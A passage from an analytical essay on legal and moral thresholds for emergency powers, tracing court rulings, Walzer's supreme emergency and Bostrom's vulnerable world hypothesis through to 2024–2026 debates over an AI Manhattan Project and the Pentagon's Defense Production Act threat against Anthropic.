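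Gerard Lawless was the first person to test these words. According to the Council of Europe, he was a builder's labourer who admitted joining the Irish Republican Army (IRA) at 20 to fight British rule in Northern Ireland. In July 1957 the Irish government detained him in a military camp without charge. It offered to release him if he promised to respect the law and leave the IRA, but he refused at first.

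In *Case of Lawless v. Ireland (No. 3)* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for Ireland. It defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". The French text of the judgment also required the danger to be imminent, a word missing from the English. The court found that the government had "reasonably deduced" such an emergency from the presence of a secret army in the country, the damage its cross-border attacks were doing to relations with Britain, and the increase in its violence since the autumn of 1956.

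This was well short of a threat to Ireland's survival. The Court observed that public institutions had continued to work more or less normally, and the IRA's border campaign of 1956–1962 killed fewer than twenty people in total. Judge Georges Maridakis proposed an even lower threshold in a separate opinion, requiring only that a situation "might imperil the normal operation of public policy".

The Court examined the remedy more carefully than the threat, which it treated only briefly, and its reasoning on the remedy is more persuasive. It considered whether ordinary courts, special courts or closing the border would have been enough, and accepted that they would not, partly because witnesses were afraid to testify. It also gave weight to the safeguards, including parliamentary supervision and a commission that could order a detainee's release.

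### The Greek Case

Army officers seized power in Greece on 21 April 1967, suspended much of the constitution and told the Council of Europe that they were derogating from the European Convention on Human Rights. They claimed to have saved the country from disorder and an imminent communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at the time investigated cases before the Court could hear them.

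In its report of November 1969 the Commission drew four conditions from *Lawless*:

1. The danger must be actual or imminent.
2. Its effects must involve the whole nation.
3. It must threaten the continuance of the community's organised life.
4. It must be exceptional, so that the measures the Convention permits in normal times are plainly inadequate.

The Commission expected the Greek government to prove that these conditions existed. It took evidence on strikes, street violence and the alleged communist plot. A majority concluded that there had been no such emergency, because the police had been able to cope with the disorder and the evidence did not show that a takeover was imminent. Greece announced that it was leaving the Council of Europe before governments could vote to suspend it.

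The Greek Case shows that an outside body can examine a claimed emergency and reject it. Rejecting the claim may be easier when the government has just overthrown a democracy, and later European rulings have given elected governments much more benefit of the doubt. The Commission also could not remove the officers, who stayed in power until 1974.

### The civil rights covenant and the Siracusa Principles

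Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, extended a similar test to countries outside Europe. A public emergency must threaten the life of the nation, and the government must officially proclaim it. A government that suspends rights must tell the other parties to the treaty which ones and why. It may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or social origin, and DeWitt's orders would probably have violated that condition.

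The treaty does not say what threatens a nation's life. In 1984 a group of international lawyers meeting in Siracusa, Sicily, tried to fill the gap. The Siracusa Principles say that the threat must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also endanger one of the following:

- the physical integrity of the population;
- the state's political independence or territorial integrity;
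- the existence or basic functioning of institutions needed to protect human rights.

The Siracusa Principles also state that economic difficulties alone do not justify emergency measures, and that a government may not act on a mere "apprehension of potential danger". Nor can a government's own view of what is necessary be conclusive, which directly addresses the mistake in *Korematsu*. The Principles are not binding, but lawyers and UN bodies often use them to interpret the covenant.

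The rule about potential danger would complicate controls on new weapons. Under a strict reading, American officials would have had to wait in 1942, when they feared a German bomb. A more sensible reading would allow precautions that would be useless if delayed, provided that officials have real evidence and keep checking it.

Most of the controls described so far, however, would not need to pass these tests. The covenant has no general right to property. A protocol to the European Convention protects possessions but lets a state take them in the public interest under conditions set by law. Both treaties also let governments restrict expression to protect national security without declaring an emergency. A European government could therefore requisition a factory or keep a weapon design secret under ordinary law, if it respected those provisions' limits. The Siracusa Principles would confine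 the national security exception to threats of force against the nation's existence, territory or independence, but governments have generally used it more freely.

### The Belmarsh case

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign nationals indefinitely if he suspected them of international terrorism and could not deport them. Many of the men could not be deported because they risked torture at home, and prosecution was often impossible because the evidence was secret or inadmissible. Britain was the only member of the Council of Europe to derogate from the right to liberty after the attacks. It held most of the men in Belmarsh prison in London.

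Nine of the detainees appealed. On 16 December 2004 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled for them by eight votes to one in *A and others v Secretary of State for the Home Department*.

Lord Hoffmann was the only judge to deny that a qualifying emergency existed. He accepted that terrorists might kill many people, but distinguished a threat to lives from a threat to the life of the nation. He reasoned that Nazi Germany and the Spanish Armada had threatened to destroy Britain's institutions and independence, whereas terrorist violence did not threaten "our existence as a civil community". He thought the real threat to a people living by its traditional laws came from "laws such as these".

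The other judges accepted the government's claim, some of them reluctantly. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, reasoned that ministers had to predict what people around the world might do, a largely political judgement on which courts should defer to them. Lord Scott had very great doubt that the danger threatened the nation's life but gave the government the benefit of that doubt. The government had not asked the House of Lords to read the secret evidence, although a lower tribunal had seen some of it.

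Seven of these eight judges nevertheless found the detention disproportionate and discriminatory. British citizens suspected of the same activities remained free, so Parliament evidently thought it could manage dangerous people by other means. A foreign detainee could also leave prison if another country would take him, and at least one had gone to France. A government would be unlikely to allow this if it believed that only prison could stop him.

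This part of the judgment offers a partial way around the problem of secret evidence. The judges compared the government's claim with the exceptions in its own law, which anyone could read, so they did not need to know how dangerous the men were. Murphy had used the same method in 1944 when he compared the treatment of Japanese Americans with that of people of German and Italian descent.

The House of Lords quashed the derogation and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention. British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament, so the men stayed in detention until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the power with restrictions that could apply to both citizens and foreigners. That July, four bombers killed 52 people in London. The attack makes it harder to dismiss the government's fears, but three of the bombers were born in Britain, so the old detention power would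 not have covered them.

The detainees then took their case to Strasbourg, where the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *A and Others v. the United Kingdom* on 19 February 2009. The Court unanimously agreed that the detention had been disproportionate, but it also accepted that there had been an emergency. It said that a government need not wait for disaster before acting and that an emergency need not be temporary. It added that it had found emergencies in earlier cases where state institutions were in less danger than Hoffmann would have required.

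Allowing an emergency to continue indefinitely weakens the test considerably, because judges then have to rely on proportionality alone to stop exceptional powers from becoming permanent. The Court's view of the threat is defensible on the facts of 2001, when nobody knew what would follow the attacks on New York and Washington, but it becomes less defensible with each year that passes without an attack.

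### The American statutes

The U.S. Congress has set a much lower threshold. In 1973 a special Senate committee led by Frank Church and Charles Mathias found that the country had been in a declared emergency for forty years. Four declarations were still in effect: Franklin Roosevelt's over the 1933 bank panic, Harry Truman's over the Korean War, and two by Richard Nixon, over a postal strike in 1970 and the balance of payments in 1971.

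Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A declaration now lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and both houses are supposed to consider every six months whether to end it. The act does not define an emergency or set a standard for how grave one must be. An early draft would have required a declaration to be essential to the country's defence, safety or well-being, but a Senate committee removed those words because it thought them too broad.

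The National Emergencies Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court held such procedures unconstitutional, and in 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. An emergency can continue without a vote in Congress, but ending one over the president's objection takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

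Congress set a threshold in IEEPA in 1977, requiring the president to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The threat can be to national security, foreign policy or the economy, so the statute covers dangers that do not threaten the nation's survival. A House committee wrote at the time that emergencies are by nature "rare and brief" and should not be confused with normal, continuing problems.

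In practice, presidents have kept some IEEPA emergencies in force for decades. The first, which Jimmy Carter declared over the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979, is still in effect. By 2025 there were roughly fifty national emergencies in effect, nearly all of them based on IEEPA. Most support sanctions against foreign governments, armed groups or criminals. Many of these targets are dangerous, and Congress has rarely objected. But a measure that has lasted more than forty years is ordinary foreign policy, even if it is called an emergency, much like the export controls that presidents kept in force after their statute expired.

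### The tariff ruling

In 2025 Donald Trump declared two IEEPA emergencies and used them to tax imports. He called the flow of illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China a public health crisis, and said that "large and persistent" trade deficits had hollowed out American manufacturing. He imposed duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners, with exceptions for some goods. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point.

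Small businesses and twelve states challenged the tariffs in court. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the statute lets the president "regulate" imports but never mentions tariffs or duties, which are a form of tax. He reasoned that when Congress lets presidents impose tariffs, it says so clearly and usually sets limits. One of the statutes he cited caps them at 15 per cent and 150 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026) notes that the decision affirmed a lower court's ruling against both sets of tariffs.

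The government had argued that judges should read emergency statutes broadly and could not review the declaration itself. Roberts rejected the first argument in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined. He repeated Jackson's warning that emergency powers tend to create emergencies, and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies were still in effect. The three other justices in the majority thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case.

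The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were an unusual and extraordinary threat. There was a good argument that they were not, since the president called them persistent and the United States had run them for about fifty years. A trade court had come closer to the issue in May 2025, when it held that the drug tariffs did not "deal with" drug trafficking but only pressured foreign governments. The Supreme Court did not need to decide that question either. A president can therefore still declare an emergency on weak grounds, as long as he uses a power the statute clearly grants.

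### Less than survival

Hoffmann's test comes closest to requiring a threat to the state's survival, but no other judge in the case adopted it and the Strasbourg court declined to follow it. Even he meant the survival of a country's institutions and independence, rather than of its people. Under *Lawless*, a campaign of violence can be an emergency even if it doesn't threaten the state's survival, and IEEPA covers damage to the economy. The Siracusa Principles are stricter, but they also cover a breakdown in the basic working of institutions. None of these tests requires a threat to humanity as a whole.

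Anyone who believes that only a threat to survival can justify extraordinary control must therefore argue that the legal threshold is too low. These cases give that argument some support, because judges have found it hard to reject a government's account of a danger. But judges have had more success reviewing the government's response, and a higher threshold would not have helped Korematsu if the Court had accepted the Army's word that the danger met it.

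The table compares the tests as courts and official bodies have understood them.

| Criterion | *Korematsu*, as the Court applied it | European Convention | Civil rights covenant, read with the Siracusa Principles | National Emergencies Act | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Gravest danger to public safety | Threat to the community's organised life | Threat to the population's physical integrity, the state's independence or territory, or basic institutions | No standard | Unusual and extraordinary threat to security, foreign policy or the economy |
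| Imminence | Required, but the Court accepted the Army's word | Actual or imminent danger | Actual, clear, present or imminent danger | No requirement | No requirement |
| Scope | A threatened military area | The whole nation, though violence in one region can be enough | The whole population and at least part of the territory | No requirement | A source wholly or largely abroad |
| Necessity | The Army's judgement | Ordinary measures plainly inadequate | Ordinary measures inadequate | No test | Action must deal with the declared threat |
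| Proportion | No independent check | No more than the situation strictly requires | The same, with no discrimination solely on grounds such as race | No test | No express test |
| Duration | Described as temporary, with no end date | While the emergency lasts, possibly for years | The shortest time needed | One year, renewable without limit | One year, renewable without limit |
| Who decides | The Army, with great deference from the Court | The government, subject to review by national courts and Strasbourg | The government, whose judgement is not conclusive | The president, unless Congress passes a law to end the emergency | The president declares the emergency; courts decide which powers the statute grants |

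## 1977–2019: the argument that only threats to survival justify such powers

Courts and treaties have let governments use emergency powers against dangers that did not threaten the state's survival. Those who want a higher threshold can draw on Michael Walzer, although he wrote about the deliberate killing of civilians in war, not the control of technology.

### Walzer's supreme emergency

The rules of war forbid armies to attack civilians deliberately. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, defended this rule even for countries with a just cause, and denied that a country gains more freedom to break the rules the more just its cause is. He allowed one exception, which he called "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger has to meet two conditions:

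1. It must be close. Disaster is imminent, and no other way of fighting offers a reasonable chance of avoiding it.
2. It must be grave, "of an unusual and horrifying kind". Losing a border province or paying heavy reparations is not enough, but the enslavement or massacre of a people is.

The danger must be both close and grave enough. Walzer thought leaders often rely on closeness alone, claiming their backs are to the wall whenever they are about to lose. He considered Nazi Germany the clearest case of a grave enough danger, because its final victory would have been "immeasurably awful".

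A Nazi victory threatened most of Europe. Walzer concluded, "though not without hesitation and worry", that a similar threat to a single nation would also permit attacks on the innocent. He reasoned that leaders may sacrifice themselves, but not their fellow citizens, to uphold a moral rule.

This left him with a puzzle, since hardly anyone thinks that a person may kill an innocent bystander to save his own life. Counting lives would not solve it, because a large nation would then have more right to kill than a small one. Walzer concluded that people can live in a world where individuals are sometimes murdered, but a world where whole peoples are enslaved or massacred would be unbearable. He ranked the survival and freedom of political communities as the highest values of international society.

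He admitted that he was not sure he could explain why a community may do what a person may not, and this is probably the weakest step in the doctrine. Waldron, in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, asks whether a country's enemies could invoke the idea as well. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends Walzer by stressing that the exemption covers only a nation that is fighting a just war and genuinely needs such attacks to avoid a morally disastrous defeat. Hitler's generals could not have invoked it in 1945, however sincerely they feared the end of Germany.

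Walzer thought that leaders who used this permission still did wrong, even when they had no better choice, because their victims kept their rights. After the war Britain did not give Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, the peerage that other well-known commanders received. Walzer thought this was unfair to Harris but had some value, because it went a little way towards admitting the wrong.

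### British bombing before and after 1942

In late 1940 the British government began telling bomber crews to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 it had ruled out docks and factories as aiming points. British bombers could fly effectively only at night. According to a 1941 study that Walzer cites, only a third of the aircraft that attacked a target dropped their bombs within five miles of it.

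From the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, German armies were winning almost everywhere, and Britain could strike Germany itself only by bombing its cities. Walzer described the decision to do so as wagering a definite crime, the killing of civilians, against the incalculable evil of a Nazi triumph. He thought British leaders had to make the wager, provided they had honestly looked for alternatives.

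Walzer's own evidence gives reason to doubt that bombing German cities would save Britain. Crews who missed by five miles had no practical targets except cities, but the same inaccuracy made them unlikely to stop a German victory. Walzer acknowledged that nobody could be sure the bombing was necessary, and he declined to put numbers on the odds.

Walzer was firmer about the later bombing. In July 1942 Churchill said that Soviet resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win, and Walzer thought the attacks on cities should have stopped then. They continued until the spring of 1945, and most of the roughly 300,000 Germans they killed died after the emergency had passed. Harris argued that the raids would shorten the war and save lives overall, but Walzer did not accept either as a reason to kill civilians deliberately.

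On this account, the permission ended almost three years before the war did, and few emergency laws end so promptly. Walzer applied the same reasoning to the atomic scientists' position after the German threat had gone.

### From bombing cities to controlling technology

If a threat to a nation's survival can excuse killing innocent people, it can presumably excuse requisitioning a factory, which is a much smaller wrong. But the claim that only such a threat can excuse requisitioning a factory needs a further premise, that taking control of a civilian technology is wrong enough to require the same justification as killing civilians.

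The argument that only threats to survival justify such powers is not credible as a claim about every kind of control. Unlike killing, taking over a radio station can be undone, and the government can pay for its use. Walzer's later work also suggests that milder measures need a lower threshold. In a 2006 preface, he argued that force short of war should face a more permissive standard than war itself. His example was the containment of Iraq from 1991 to 2003, which included an arms embargo and United Nations inspections to prevent the development of weapons of mass destruction. He thought a reasonable perception of danger justified these measures, even without a supreme emergency. Iraq had recently invaded a neighbour and massacred its own people, so the example does not transfer directly to a law-abiding company.

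The premise is more plausible if it covers only the strongest controls. A state monopoly on a field of knowledge, or secrecy that no outsider can review, makes it harder for citizens to govern themselves, and the freedom of a political community is part of what Walzer's exception is meant to protect. With the premise added, the survival-only argument runs as follows:

1. Extraordinary control of a technology overrides rights that people ordinarily hold against the state, such as the rights to own property and to publish.
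2. Only a close threat to survival is grave enough to override those rights.
3. A past case supports similar control now only if the reason that justified it then also applies now.

A past case therefore supports control now only if there was a close threat to survival then and there is one today, in the same sense of "survival".

Premise 2 is the most disputed. Coleman argues in *Even Dirtier Hands in War* that supreme emergency needs no special rule, because it is one case among others in which violating some people's rights is justified. If he is right, the standard of justification does not suddenly change when survival is at stake. The reason required becomes stronger as the wrong becomes more serious, so a modest control needs only a modest reason.

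### Four objections

Most past controls, including those on radio and encryption, responded to threats less serious than a threat to survival. A supporter of the argument can consistently reply that many of those controls were therefore wrong, but this leaves the early Manhattan Project as almost the only justified American precedent.

*The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if supreme emergencies exist as Walzer describes them, then every situation in which a country may justifiably wage war is one. More wartime precedents would then count, but the supreme-emergency threshold would exclude far less than its supporters want.

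A disaster can also be terrible without threatening a government's survival. In *The Emergency Constitution*, the constitutional scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) warned that the next major terrorist attack might kill hundreds of thousands of people, or even millions. He argued that the American government would still survive, because terrorists have no rival administration to put in its place. But it would be strange to forbid a government any extraordinary power after the loss of a city.

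The best reply is that legislatures can deal with such disasters through ordinary laws, with compensation and judicial review, and that the survival threshold applies only when a government wants to escape those limits. This reply is convincing for slow dangers, such as a shortage, but less so for the first days after an attack, before a legislature can meet.

Leaders can inflate any threat, and a survival threshold gives them a reason to do so. In 1939, for example, Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, through which ships carried Swedish iron ore to Germany. Walzer judged that the British were then hoping for a quick victory, not trying to avert defeat. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply.

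Supporters can answer that officials will exaggerate whatever the threshold is, and that a claim about survival is fairly specific. Critics can ask who would destroy what, how soon, and why milder measures would not prevent it, whereas a vague appeal to national security is much harder to question. But someone independent has to ask these questions and see the evidence, which did not happen in *Korematsu*.

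Once a government has shown that survival is at stake, it may also claim that nothing is forbidden. Walzer himself wrote that "necessity knows no rules". Article 16 of the French constitution lets the president take whatever measures the circumstances require, without excluding any. Charles de Gaulle invoked it in 1961 against a military revolt in Algeria, and critics complained that he kept it in force for months after the revolt failed.

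A supporter can reply that the threshold determines when a government may use extraordinary powers, not how far it may go. Walzer's condemnation of the bombing after 1942 shows that necessity can set limits. Germany's constitution also restricts emergency powers, for example by allowing the government to hold people without a judicial hearing for no more than four days. These are good answers, but a supporter who gives them concedes that a survival threshold is not enough without a separate rule on proportion.

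### Deference, illegality and rising majorities

After the September 2001 attacks, American legal scholars proposed several other accounts of emergency power, which depend less on how grave the threat is and more on who decides.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject a fixed threshold for emergency powers in their 2007 book *Terror in the Balance*. They argue that a government has to trade liberty against security, so a moderately worse threat justifies moderately stronger powers. They think officials strike this balance better than judges, who know less and act more slowly. They conclude that courts should uphold any emergency measure that has a rational basis, which in practice means almost all of them.

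A trade-off fits the history of technology controls better than a single threshold, because it explains why a priority order for masks needs less justification than a state monopoly. Posner and Vermeule also doubt that emergency powers inevitably accumulate. The record is mixed. Congress let the harshest parts of the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953, but a 1917 power over foreign exchange was still in force in 1933, when Roosevelt used it to close the banks.

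Posner and Vermeule's case for deference is weaker, because it relies on officials to use their better information honestly, and in *Korematsu* the government's lawyers withheld such information from the Court. Posner and Vermeule could answer that a more demanding court would have been deceived as well. But the judges in the Belmarsh case found a detention power disproportionate without reading the secret evidence.

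The legal scholar Oren Gross worries that when judges stretch the law to approve an emergency measure, their ruling remains as a precedent for the next one. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that officials who believe a catastrophe leaves them no choice should break the law and publicly admit it. The public can then approve what they did or let the courts hold them liable. Gross expects officials to hesitate because they cannot know in advance which will happen.

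Abraham Lincoln's enlargement of the army in 1861 roughly fits this model, because Congress approved it afterwards. Harry Truman also reported his seizure of the steel mills to Congress the next morning, but he claimed it was lawful. Ackerman objects that officials who treat lawlessness as a virtue after a terrifying attack may stir up more fear and never return to legal rule. Secret programmes such as the Manhattan Project are also a problem for the model, because citizens cannot approve or punish what they have not heard of.

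Ackerman proposes short emergencies that become harder to renew. He calls the traditional justification for emergency powers "existential" because it assumes that the state's survival is at stake. He would replace it with reassurance, meaning that after a major attack the government must show frightened citizens that it is acting to prevent another. Because the state will survive, he worries less that it will be too weak at first than that it will be too strong for years afterwards.

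Under Ackerman's "supermajoritarian escalator", the executive could act alone for a week or two. A simple majority of the legislature could then extend the emergency for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 per cent of the votes, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later one 80 per cent. A fairly small minority could therefore end the emergency. In a shorter version for The American Prospect, he said he had no stake in the exact figures.

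Ackerman took some inspiration from the Roman Republic, where an official could appoint a dictator for up to six months but could not appoint himself. Rome had about ninety dictators in three centuries, and according to Ackerman none of them overstayed. Israel shows why he does not trust simple majorities. It has been under an official state of emergency since its creation, and its parliament can renew the emergency each year by a simple majority.

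Critics attacked the scheme on civil liberties grounds. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, oppose letting ordinary constitutional law openly give way to a separate emergency regime. Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objects to the preventive detention the scheme would allow. Ackerman accepts that the police would detain many innocent people, and proposes paying them for the time they lost.

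He designed the escalator for detention. It would suit a brief requisition or an allocation order fairly well, but not a long technical programme. Between the taking of land at Oak Ridge in October 1942 and the first atomic test in July 1945, Congress would have had to renew the emergency more than a dozen times by an 80 per cent majority, and could hardly have debated the renewals without revealing the secret project. A government that wants such a programme would do better to ask for an ordinary statute.

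### Bostrom and the survival of humanity

Walzer and Ackerman were mainly concerned with the survival of political communities. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered disasters that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argued that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error, because nobody could learn from the first error, so they would have to act before any such disaster happened.

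In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom applies this reasoning to technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government might close every physics department and then try to confiscate the country's glass. He thinks the secret would leak anyway, and that nihilists, extortionists and people who were merely curious would destroy many cities.

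His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts;
- no reliable mechanism exists for solving global problems when states' vital interests conflict;
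- people's motives vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom extends the argument for emergency control from the state to humanity, but he drops both of Walzer's conditions to do so. He sets the threshold for gravity below extinction, at "devastation", which covers anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people (more than a billion) or a fall of over half in world output that lasts more than a decade. He reasons that even people who deeply distrust surveillance would accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. His case for preventive control therefore does not support a rule that strictly limits such powers to threats to survival.

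The danger does not have to be imminent either. If one person could destroy a city with household materials, a government that waited for an imminent threat would act too late. Bostrom writes that in some scenarios constant worldwide surveillance would have to be in place before anyone invented the technology. He also suggests milder measures against particular dangers, such as licensing amateur biologists and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers. The Next Web (2019) described his most general remedies, which include worldwide surveillance and restricting technological development, as "terrifying".

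*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. This is true, but a few could be enough if the technology is easy to use, and even one person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. The essay also questions whether technological development has to continue. Bostrom's hypothesis is about what happens if it does, so this objection suggests another remedy more than it refutes him, though stopping development everywhere would also take a great deal of global control.

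A more serious objection is that a world government able to watch everyone all the time might fall into the hands of a tyrant whom nobody could remove. This could permanently reduce humanity's potential, which Bostrom includes in his own definition of an existential catastrophe. Heavy surveillance might also radicalise people who would otherwise have been harmless.

The argument also gives no point at which the powers should end. However many safe inventions people make, the next one could be a black ball, so no government could ever announce that the danger had passed. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He adds that policy decisions must also weigh other considerations. An open question may justify research and monitoring, but it is a poor basis for powers reserved for emergencies.

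### An illustration of false alarms

Real threats to survival are rare, so even fairly careful officials are wrong most of the time when they announce one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose officials examine 1,000 possible threats, of which 5 per cent are real. They raise the alarm in 90 per cent of the real cases and 20 per cent of the unreal ones, which produces 45 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

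| | Real threat | No real threat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| No alarm | 5 | 760 | 765 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 235 alarms, or about 19 per cent, are correct. The officials judge most real and most unreal threats correctly, but unreal threats are so much more common that false alarms outnumber correct ones.

If independent reviewers with the same error rates examined each of the 235 alarms and judged the evidence for themselves, they would confirm about 40 of the real threats and 38 of the unreal ones, so a confirmed alarm would be right slightly more than half the time. If they simply trusted the officials, as the majority did in *Korematsu*, the figure would stay at 19 per cent. But independent review would also raise the number of real threats that the government misses from five to nine or ten.

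### When a missed threat is irreversible

An alarm that is right 19 per cent of the time can still be worth acting on if a missed threat would destroy a state or humanity. Acting on every alarm in the illustration would mean imposing 235 controls to prevent 45 disasters, or about five for each disaster. Most people would accept five priority orders, four of them needless, to save a country. But this assumes that the controls always work. If they worked only one time in ten, the government would have to impose about 52 for each disaster it prevented.

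This reasoning is easy to abuse because a large enough loss makes even a tiny probability seem decisive, as Judge Warren's ruling against *The Progressive* showed. Officials also have less reason to be careful if they know that nobody will question an alarm about survival. If they raised the alarm in 60 per cent of cases where the threat wasn't real, instead of 20 per cent, only about 7 per cent of alarms would be right.

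Some controls are irreversible too. American officials developed the atomic bomb to guard against a German one, and in Bostrom's terms, nobody can un-invent it. A worldwide surveillance system might be almost as hard to abolish. When both the threat and the remedy could be permanent, the harm from a missed threat is not enough by itself to decide whether the remedy is justified.

Irreversibility is a better argument for acting early than for acting drastically. A government could respond to an alarm at once with a measure it can withdraw, such as a demand for information or a temporary licensing rule, and keep or strengthen it only if independent reviewers confirm the threat. This would avoid most of the dangerous delay of waiting for a review before acting. It would fail against a threat that only a drastic and permanent measure could stop. A government that claims to face such a threat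 should have to show why nothing milder would work.

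## 2024–2026: emergency law and the Manhattan Project in AI policy

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about the future of AI. He inferred from trends in computing power and software that AI systems might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027, and might far surpass people soon afterwards. He thought that the first country to reach that point would gain a decisive military advantage, and that the survival of democratic states was therefore at stake. He also feared that people might lose control of such systems.

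### Calls for an AI Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge through what he called "the Project", which he compared to the Manhattan Project. He retold the story of the unpublished graphite measurements to argue that AI companies should guard their research more closely. He expected the companies to join a national effort more or less voluntarily, without the government seizing anything, and then work with the Pentagon much as the aircraft maker Lockheed Martin does.

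Aschenbrenner's fear of China is a reason to hurry, but his fear of losing control is a reason to slow down. He argued that a secure American lead would give engineers time to be careful. The original Manhattan Project is a discouraging example, because nobody in authority seriously reviewed whether to continue after the German threat had gone.

In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. Under the proposal, the government would sign long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission had offered little evidence that China's government was racing for AGI. American officials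 also knew little about the German bomb programme in 1942, but the United States was already at war with Germany.

President Trump used the comparison for a more modest project when he signed an executive order on 24 November 2025 launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy is to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories so that AI systems can speed up research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors. Several of those laboratories, including Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, date from the Manhattan Project. Trump's stated aim was American leadership in technology, and he did not claim that the country's survival depended on the mission.

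### Funding and compulsion

Private companies take part in the Genesis Mission voluntarily, and the work depends on money that Congress has already provided. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The mission has been compared to the Manhattan Project and uses some of the same laboratories, but it does not involve compulsory land purchases or secrecy orders.

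The commission's plan included one element of compulsion. The commission wanted the Secretary of Defense to give AI-related goods a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings under Title I of the Defense Production Act (DPA). A chip maker would have had to fill the programme's orders before those of its other customers, including most weapons makers. The Manhattan District needed its AAA rating because money alone could not buy scarce parts in 1943. The case for a priority rating is weaker for AI companies, which can outbid most other buyers of advanced chips.

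Some critics thought such a programme would be dangerous even if everyone joined it willingly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, warned that China would not wait for the United States to gain a decisive advantage, and might sabotage the project. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, argued in 2024 that merging Western efforts into one project would concentrate too much power. Both objections are to concentrating the work, so they would remain even if Congress funded the programme generously and paid every company a fair price.

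### The ultimatum of 24 February 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Anthropic had a $200 million agreement with the department and was the first developer of leading AI models to deploy them on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department started using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and in September it insisted on "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up all its restrictions except bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

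In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until that Friday to accept the language. Hegseth said that if Amodei refused, he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

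Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, a far stronger power than the Title VII authority behind Joe Biden's reporting duty.

### What Title I could compel

The day after the meeting, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the answer depended on what the government asked for. Title I's priority power would give the Pentagon the same Claude as other customers, only sooner. Nobody disputed that power, but it would not have removed the restrictions.

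Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. These broader powers are largely untested. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who found that the government had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

Rozenshtein asks whether the act lets the government demand a product that a company does not make. Some agencies have assumed it does. Baker thinks Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to grant that power. The Commerce Department's regulations also normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. If the act covers only existing products, the case depends on whether the version of Claude the Pentagon wants is a new product.

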